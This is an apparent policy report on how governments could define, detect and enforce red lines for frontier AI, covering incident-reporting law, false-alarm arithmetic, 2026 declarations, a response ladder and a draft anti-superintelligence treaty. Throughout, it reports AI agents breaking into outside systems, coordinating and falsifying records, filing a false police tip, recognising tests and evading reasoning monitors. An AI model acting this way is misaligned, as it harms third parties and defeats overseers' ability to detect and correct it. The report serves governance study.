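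It is also unclear whether the EU's rules cover models that are not on the European market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release did most of the damage in July. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its release on 9 July, during the incident, probably gave the EU a stronger basis for requiring a report. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the intrusion but did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems in May.

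California's threshold is higher still. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model, or loss of control over one, only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer decides whether the risk has increased that much, which is hard to judge.

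The American agencies chose a broader definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that their guidance counts a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, for example one who hides instructions in a web page. The guidance comes closest to what a loss-of-control trigger would need, but it is voluntary. A White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it was still designing the disclosure process.

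None of these rules requires anyone to inform an international body. EU law lets regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts, but none of the rules provides an equivalent channel between the United States and China.

### Why the disclosures of 2026 were hard to compare

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide how, when and what to report. As a result, two disclosures can describe similar behaviour but share almost no figures.

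Between July and September, Anthropic's count of incidents rose by one, but the apparent rate per transcript fell by a factor of about 2,500. The rate fell because the wider search behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) included a huge amount of material in which a break-in was never likely. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident only because it was assembling transcripts for METR and found a set that its first search had left out.

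AISI's much higher rate for Mythos 5 came from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this was AISI's standard practice for cyber tests at the time but no longer is, so even AISI's future results may not be comparable with these.

Dates are inconsistent too. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic hadn't noticed the tip for nearly all of that time, so a rule requiring a report within days of detection would have made little difference. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. The public heard about it in October.

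Some incidents have no obvious reporter. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in June in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The worm adapted its strategy as it moved between devices. If someone released a similar worm using a downloaded model, the model's developer might not know about it, and rules that apply only to frontier developers would produce no report.

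### Proposals for better reports

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and for ways to identify agents so that investigators can trace their actions. Traceable agents would have helped in July, when Hugging Face had to disclose the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. It sets research priorities and does not commit anyone to adopting them, but it is evidence that American and Chinese experts can agree on these measures.

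LawAI's proposals for California are more specific. Developers would have to report certain observable events whether or not they caused harm:

- unauthorised access to an unreleased model, or theft of it
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure

This list would suit a treaty because officials in different countries could apply it without guessing a model's goals. LawAI would also apply the duty to every model a frontier developer makes. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the main model in the July intrusion exceeded that figure.

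GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, and a pilot of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties. Hoefer explains that companies might need this encouragement because a frank report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew, which is as useful to someone suing the company as it is for preventing the next incident. A treaty would give companies more reason to keep quiet, because a report could halt their research. It might also discourage them from looking for incidents, so LawAI would require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures as well as report incidents.

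None of this would reveal how far a company had automated its own research, since that can happen without any incident. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that American developers file confidential quarterly reports on this automation, using figures that auditors can check, and report any material change within four business days. Other governments would still depend on the US government to share this information.

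### What tests can miss

Even full access to a model may not reveal what it would do outside a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Testers could miss misbehaviour if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of ten runs when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If testers give it 43 runs, as AISI gave Mythos 5, and it recognises none of them as tests, they have only a 1% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it recognises 80% of tests, it misbehaves in one run in 50 on average, and that chance rises to 42%.

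Detection can also come late because companies often use their strongest models internally before outsiders can examine them, and some are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A treaty that required tests only before public release would not have applied to Model 2 or to the main model in the July intrusion.

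METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its unreleased models, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

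This result is worrying for any trigger that relies on companies' own assessments. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, that reason for reassurance will stop holding as they improve, and the company might not notice when it does. However, the review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. For its November review of automated research, METR had much more internal data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

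Companies increasingly use AI to check AI. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. No team of people could have read that many. But if models share a blind spot or act to protect one another, the checker could fail to report what the regulator needs to know. The Singapore Consensus makes finding ways to verify such oversight a research priority.

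Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, so companies make few claims that an auditor could check. Her objection applies most strongly to red lines about a model's behaviour. Inspectors could still verify how many operations a training run used, but they would not learn from that whether anyone could control the resulting model.

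### How many alarms would be real

Detection can also fail by raising too many false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 large AI projects, of which 1% break the agreement, using a test that flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant projects. The test would flag 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 compliant projects, so about 15% of the 585 alarms would be real.

A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish more than five innocent projects for every guilty one. The test is fairly good, since an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 15%. But violations are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent projects produces more false alarms than true ones.

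A second test helps a great deal if it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's. Inspectors would apply it to the 585 flagged projects:

| | Violators | Innocent projects | Chance that a project is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| First test raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
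| Only the first test raises an alarm | 9 | about 470 | 2% |

Waiting for both alarms lowers the share of violations that inspectors catch from 90% to 81%. Acting on either alarm would catch 99% of them, but only about 9% of the flagged projects would have crossed the line. A sensible regime could ask questions or inspect after one alarm, and require both before taking severe measures.

It is difficult to find a second test that is independent of the first. If inspectors flag a project for unusual power use that is really caused by a faulty cooling system, a second power meter will probably raise the same false alarm. If half of the falsely flagged projects also fail the second test, the chance of a violation after two alarms is only 25%. An employee's account would be better confirmation, because a faulty cooling system would not lead someone to report a secret training run.

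Pieces of intelligence that seem independent can come from the same source. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited several sources. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence on those laboratories had come from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

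## Who declares a crossing, and what happens next

Acting on a crossing requires someone to decide that the evidence is good enough, and nobody has that job for AI. Two documents that governments signed in the autumn of 2026 touch on this decision and show roughly how much states are currently willing to put in writing.

### The Call for Control

The President of the Republic of Finland published the first document, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. It calls on companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

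Those last words describe an incomplete trigger. The signatories ask states only to explore creating the institution, so it may never exist. The signatories set no thresholds and don't say who would declare that a model had reached one. They also made capability the trigger, although their opening paragraphs mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. An episode like the July intrusion might not count unless the institution took it as proof of a new capability.

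The response to a crossing is only a meeting. Making states or their companies stop something would take an institution with the power to compel them. The UN can already convene states, since Article 99 of its Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council. Guterres invoked it on 6 December 2023 over the war in Gaza. The Council met, but two days later the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution that 13 of the 15 members supported. An AI institution that could only convene states might get no further. It would still be useful, because a threshold agreed in advance would settle whether to meet, and technical staff could tell ministers what had happened.

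The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed at launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. More than 27 heads of state and government have now signed. Without the United States and China, however, the institution would mostly bring together states that have no frontier developer to stop.

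### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

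The list of signatories was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of the states but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch version also adds verification to the areas that need urgent results. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

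| | What the signatories commit to | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will have fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations, including during training and internal use | When a developer has to use them |
| Alerts | All will take part in information sharing, reporting and early warning | How to classify incidents, and whether to create a joint mechanism |
| Evaluation | All will work on a common framework and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Which models outsiders may test, and how much access they get |

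The shutdown commitment is the most concrete. It covers internal use, which matters because OpenAI had not released the main model in the July intrusion. But although developers must be able to shut a system down, the commitment never requires them to do so. It also applies only to operations "within their control", which sensibly excludes open models that other people have downloaded. Read literally, it also excludes a system that has copied itself onto somebody else's servers, when the ability to shut it down would matter most.

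The signatories recognise the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as reports of incidents. This is broader than California's rule, which mostly applies after a death or injury. But recognising the value of sharing is weaker than promising to share, and the signatories agree only to explore "whether" a joint alert mechanism would help.

The declaration's firmest wording is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This binds nobody where no such standard exists, and Schwab and colleagues found that few governments have prohibited dangerous capabilities in binding law. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help detect crossings in any case.

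The declaration is voluntary, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. In practice, the limits have to come before enforcement, since nobody can declare a crossing until the limits are agreed.

### The Security Council meeting

Between the Call and the Paris Declaration, the Security Council met on 23 September to discuss frontier AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

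The four invited speakers disagreed about a good deal, but all, including Delangue, wanted better incident reporting. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and, as Stanciuc reports, licences for frontier AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a rapid system for reporting and classifying incidents, and common standards for measuring capabilities. Amodei proposed verification systems, common tests for loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

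Altman also came close to proposing a red line. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. That rule would require developers to prove safety before building, as the Beijing scientists had wanted. He did not say who would judge the evidence, but Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

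The permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, were further apart. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards. China's ambassador asked for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any dialogue based on consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States opposed global governance of AI altogether.

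So at least two of the five permanent members would probably reject an institution that could overrule them. China's position is less clear. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution in July 2025, but it was not among the Call's initial signatories. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Neither country signed the Paris Declaration, so the first useful notification may come through a bilateral channel of this kind.

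### Three existing triggers

States have already created triggers for responding to other dangers. Three examples differ in almost every part of their design: the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a health emergency, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can refer a country to the UN Security Council, and the "snapback" mechanism restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025.

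| | WHO health emergency | IAEA referral | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The WHO's Director-General, usually after a state's report | IAEA inspectors, who report through their Director General to the board | Any state taking part in the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Evidence needed | An extraordinary event that threatens other states through international spread and may need a coordinated response | A breach of a state's safeguards agreement, or an inability to verify that it has not diverted nuclear material | One participant's belief that another has significantly failed to keep the deal |
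| Who votes | Nobody, though an expert committee advises | The board's 35 members, by simple majority | The Security Council, on whether to keep sanctions lifted |
| Can a veto stop it? | No | Not on the board, but a veto can stop the Council from acting afterwards | No, a veto can only help bring sanctions back |
| What follows automatically | No binding measures; the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed | The Council receives a report | The earlier UN sanctions return after 30 days |

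The WHO's rules have the best-designed first step. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it with four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Officials can therefore disagree about how serious an outbreak is and still agree that they have to report it.

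One person then makes the declaration, which prevents deadlock. In July 2022 the expert committee on mpox split nine to six against declaring an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. States probably tolerate this discretion because so little follows from a declaration. When Tedros declared an emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020, he advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but many governments imposed them.

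The IAEA's board makes a more formal finding, but it has no power over what happens after it reports a case to the UN Security Council. It found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported the case in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, but Russia and China opposed the referral and the Council did nothing. The evidence and procedure were sound enough in both cases, so the outcome depended on what the Council's permanent members wanted.

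Snapback kept Russia and China from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days of a complaint to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

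Russia and China argued that the three countries had no right to start the process, and refused to recognise the result. The United States had faced a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. A treaty on AI would have to specify when a state loses the right to report a crossing, for example by barring inspectors itself.

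Making a response easier to start also makes mistaken responses more likely. Suppose eight states can each start a halt, and each has a 5% chance per year of doing so wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance of at least one needless halt in any given year. If a halt instead needs the consent of five states, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing when the danger is real, all five will agree only 33% of the time. The first rule would often lead to needless halts, and the second would usually fail to stop a real danger, even though each state is fairly reliable.

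There are also no earlier AI sanctions to restore, so states would have to agree on a halt in advance, suspend it as long as everyone complied, and let it take effect after a complaint unless enough of them voted to block it. The Security Council's permanent members accepted this arrangement for Iran, which has no veto, but the United States and China would have to accept it for their own companies.

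### How sure a government has to be

None of the three regimes gives a figure for how confident officials must be before they act. A simple calculation suggests what that figure should depend on.

Let *p* be the probability that a reported crossing is real. Let *C* be the cost of a halt that turns out to be needless. Let *H* be the harm that a halt would avert if the crossing is real, after subtracting the cost of the halt. Halting brings a gain of *H* with probability *p* and a loss of *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average when

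*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and dividing by *C* + *H* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Only the ratio of the two amounts matters. Here are two sets of invented numbers:

| | One company stops one kind of test for two weeks | Everyone stops large training runs for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if needless, *C* | $50 million | $600 billion |
| Harm averted if the crossing is real, *H* | $950 million | $900 billion |
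| Confidence needed | 5% | 40% |

In the earlier example with 10,000 projects, one alarm raised the chance of a violation to 15%, and two independent alarms raised it to 77%. One alarm is therefore enough for the short stop, but the worldwide halt needs both. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, two alarms raise the chance to only 25%, which is still too low for the worldwide halt.

States will disagree about whether to halt even if they agree on the evidence. Suppose the country that hosts the developers bears the whole $600 billion cost of a needless halt but would suffer only a quarter of the harm, or $225 billion. It must be 73% confident that a halt is needed before halting is in its interest. A country with no AI industry, bearing almost none of the cost, would favour a halt on very weak evidence. Neither should decide alone, and it would help to set the standard of evidence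 before anyone knows whose company is under suspicion.

The required confidence also depends on how well the halt works. If developers outside the agreement continue and the halt averts only half the harm, *H* falls to $450 billion and the required confidence rises from 40% to 57%. A halt that China or the United States did not join would therefore need stronger evidence than one that both joined.

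For the worst catastrophes, the formula would require governments to halt everything without waiting for an alarm. If *H* is $100 trillion, the worldwide halt needs only 0.6% confidence, and in the example 1% of projects were in violation before anyone had run a test. Someone who believes those numbers should want a permanent ban, since a trigger would add nothing. People who doubt them can reply that nobody can tell a 0.6% risk of this kind from a 0.06% one. Much of the disagreement between supporters of bans and supporters of triggers is about whether such small probabilities are meaningful.

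### A response ladder

The calculation also suggests that governments should respond in steps, because cheap measures need much less confidence than expensive ones. In the earlier example of 585 alarms, if regulators suspended every flagged project at once, they would avert $950 million of harm in each of the 90 real cases and waste $50 million in each of the 495 false ones. The net benefit would be about $61 billion.

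Now suppose they first inspect all 585 projects at $10 million each, and the inspection works as the second test. They then suspend 81 violators and about 25 innocent projects, for a net benefit of about $70 billion. Inspecting first is better than suspending at once unless more than about 12% of the harm in the real cases happens during the inspection. For example, an agent that is currently breaking into hospitals should be stopped before anyone studies it.

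A treaty could combine the WHO's reporting rules, the IAEA's inspectors and board, and the reversed vote of snapback:

| Step | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Evidence needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | The developer, the victim or any state | Nobody | An event on an agreed list | A report reaches all member states within 24 hours |
| 2. Inquiry | The institution's director | Nobody | A credible report | Developers keep their logs and check them within three days |
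| 3. Inspection | The director, on expert advice | Two thirds of a board of member states | About 2% confidence that a line has been crossed | Inspectors see transcripts, question staff and test the model |
| 4. Narrow suspension | The director, or any five states | Two thirds of the board | About 5% | The developer stops the model or the type of test for two weeks |
| 5. General halt | Two thirds of the board, including most states that host frontier developers | Enough states to defeat that vote | About 40%, from independent sources | All developers stop training runs above a compute threshold for six months |

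The fourth step uses the reversed vote, so a suspension takes effect unless the board blocks it. The fifth needs a vote in favour, because a mistake at that level does far more harm and a few states could otherwise use the procedure against a rival's industry. Both measures expire unless the board renews them. The time limits would reassure developers that a false alarm won't shut them down for good, but the limits also let a dangerous project restart if the board can't agree on renewal.

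The July intrusion illustrates how this ladder would work. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, so it would have had to file a report by 14 July, even though it didn't know whose agents they were. The director would then have asked every frontier developer to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. With three days to answer, OpenAI could have identified its own agents by 17 July, two days before its alarm went off.

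At that point there would have been little doubt that a system had taken serious, unauthorised action against an outsider. The director could have started an inspection and suspended OpenAI's cyber tests at the same time. The suspension might have prevented the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. Inspectors who started on 17 July and worked as fast as METR's investigators would have known by about 23 July that the agents had coordinated and falsified records.

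The conditions for the fifth step, a general halt, would not have been met. A general halt requires evidence that the danger extends beyond one company, and Anthropic did not disclose its incidents until 30 July or blame them partly on its models until September. Even then, it would have been hard to argue that governments should be 40% confident that a worldwide halt was necessary.

### Legal routes

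The ladder would need a legal basis. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts. International law offers several routes, which differ mainly in whom they bind and who can block them.

A treaty can contain all five steps, but it binds only the states that join. A short treaty on notification would be the easiest to negotiate, and the response to Chernobyl is a good precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. By 26 September states had adopted a convention that requires governments to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the Soviet Union signed it. The convention doesn't require anyone to shut down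 a reactor, which is presumably one reason states agreed on it in only five months.

The Security Council can bind every UN member without a new treaty if it finds a threat to international peace. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution on AI could require every government to make its developers report incidents, or could give governments the power to order a shutdown. It would need nine votes and no veto, so the United States, China and Russia would all have to let it pass.

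A government that knows AI agents on its territory are attacking computers abroad may already have a legal duty to warn the country under attack, by analogy with a 1949 ruling. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible when British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. No court has applied this rule to AI, and it would not help if the government didn't know about the attack, as would probably have been the case in July.

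The UN General Assembly could ask the court to clarify these duties, and no state could veto the request. It made a similar request about climate change in 2023, and in July 2025 the court advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court's answer would not be binding, but it could give governments common ground for the first two steps of the ladder. Inspections, suspensions and a general halt would still require the consent of the states where the developers are based.

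## Enforcing the line against states and companies

A state or company that has accepted a red line may still cross it later if cheating pays. As in the earlier game between two rivals, a self-interested party complies only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, the condition is

*qF* > *G*

Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual sales could earn an extra €200 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early. If regulators catch half of all such violations and fine offenders 3% of their sales, the expected fine is €300 million, so the company is better off running the test. If regulators catch only a quarter, the expected fine is €150 million, and the company can expect to profit from skipping the test.

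Now suppose the company believes that a forbidden training run has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence worth €5 trillion to it. The expected gain from cheating is then €500 billion. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed €1 trillion to deter it, or fifty years of the company's sales, and nobody could collect it.

It helps much more if the authorities stop the project when they catch it, because the cheat then loses the prize as well. Cheating brings the gain only with probability 1 − *q*, and the condition becomes

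*qF* > (1 − *q*)*G*

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the authorities stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €1,000 billion | €500 billion |
| 90% | €556 billion | €56 billion |
| 99% | €505 billion | €5 billion |

A large company could pay €5 billion. But *q* in the right-hand column is the chance that inspectors both notice a violation in time and somebody acts on it. If inspectors notice 90% of violations and governments act on 60% of those, *q* is only 54%.

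### Licences, fines, liability and market bans

*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both told the Council that voluntary restraint is not enough. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel companies to follow the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

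The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into this summer's break-ins. These could open in December or slip to January. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether their agents had reached any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said it had so far done nothing else and was still assessing the replies.

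A formal investigation would therefore begin about five months after the July intrusion. Its legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not apply at all to a company that built superintelligence and kept it for internal use.

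Liability makes a company pay its victims. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil argues for changes that would make companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for what their systems do. Courts usually award damages for harm that has happened, and the July intrusion seems to have done little lasting harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed punitive damages that reflect the risk a company ran. Suppose an incident costs its victims $1 million, but the same conduct had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm was $100 million, so the company would pay about that much instead of $1 million. A court would have to estimate the probability of the larger harm, which would be difficult.

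In September the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked every country for stronger measures. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, lists licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Each of these does something that a fine cannot:

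- A government can refuse or withdraw a licence before the company has the prize.
- An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.
- Exclusion can cost far more than a fine. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the company's €20 billion in sales, exclusion costs it €4 billion a year, compared with a maximum fine of €600 million.

All of these tools depend on the company's own government enforcing the law, or at least not interfering. If that government is backing the project, other states have to pressure the government itself.

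### North Korea

North Korea is the standard example of a state that breaks an arms control treaty and accepts the consequences. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declarations. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in return for American aid. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

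Detection worked, since inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, but enforcement failed. American officials considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. China, North Korea's main trading partner, did not want its neighbour to collapse. The heaviest sanctions came in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had the weapons that made attacking it so dangerous. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now estimates that North Korea has about 50 warheads.

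The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. An AI treaty with a similar clause would let a state collect chips and expertise as a member in good standing and keep them after leaving. Leaving should therefore bring at least the same response as violating the treaty.

Some advocates of a ban think that few states would want to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence would be global suicide, and that leaders who understood this would have much less reason to break a treaty. Suppose a leader values controlling a superintelligence at 100 and losing control of it at −1,000. Building is worthwhile only if 100*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of keeping control. This requires *s* to be above about 91%,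 so a leader who is 80% confident of keeping control should refuse to build.

The most confident leader is the one who defects. If ten states could build superintelligence and each has a 5% chance of having a leader confident enough to defect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. The page allows for such a leader and relies on an alliance of world powers that understand the danger, but that alliance would still need a way to enforce the line.

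### A draft treaty against superintelligence

North Korea had its own uranium and built its own reactor, but an AI project needs chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that controlled this supply could stop most states from starting an AI project.

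*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty based on that control. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the paper in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Other states would have a reason to join because members could usually buy AI chips from one another but would usually refuse to sell them to outsiders.

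The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so it would count any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

| Part of the draft | What members would have to do | Main objection |
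|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Ban training runs above 10^24 operations; get approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24; keep further training of existing models below 10^23 | Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them |
| Monitored data centres | Within 120 days, put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared site open to inspectors | Small clusters are hard to find |
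| Chip production | Track new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and halt production wherever tracking fails | China is developing its own supply chain |
| Research restrictions | Ban or monitor work on better general-purpose training methods, decentralised training and better AI chips | Governments would have to watch researchers and restrict what they publish |
| Steps against violators | Start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means | The Council could not agree to act against one of its own members |
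| Lifting the ban | Wait for a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus and strong controls on misuse | The ban could last for decades, and there is no agreed test for ending it |

The training limit is a tenth of the EU's figure and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict which model will be dangerous. They calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

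A cheat could hide more than 16 chips, though. At the same speed, about 130 chips costing roughly $4 million would reach the limit in three months. By the draft's estimate, 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, 1,000 may or may not be, and fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A determined state could therefore probably exceed the limit by a little. The low limit gives inspectors a margin for error, because performing 10^26 operations in three months, a hundred times the limit, would take about 13,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably find.

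If efficiency tripled every year, better algorithms would use up that margin in about four years, which is the draft's main reason for restricting research. A single invention can also raise efficiency without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

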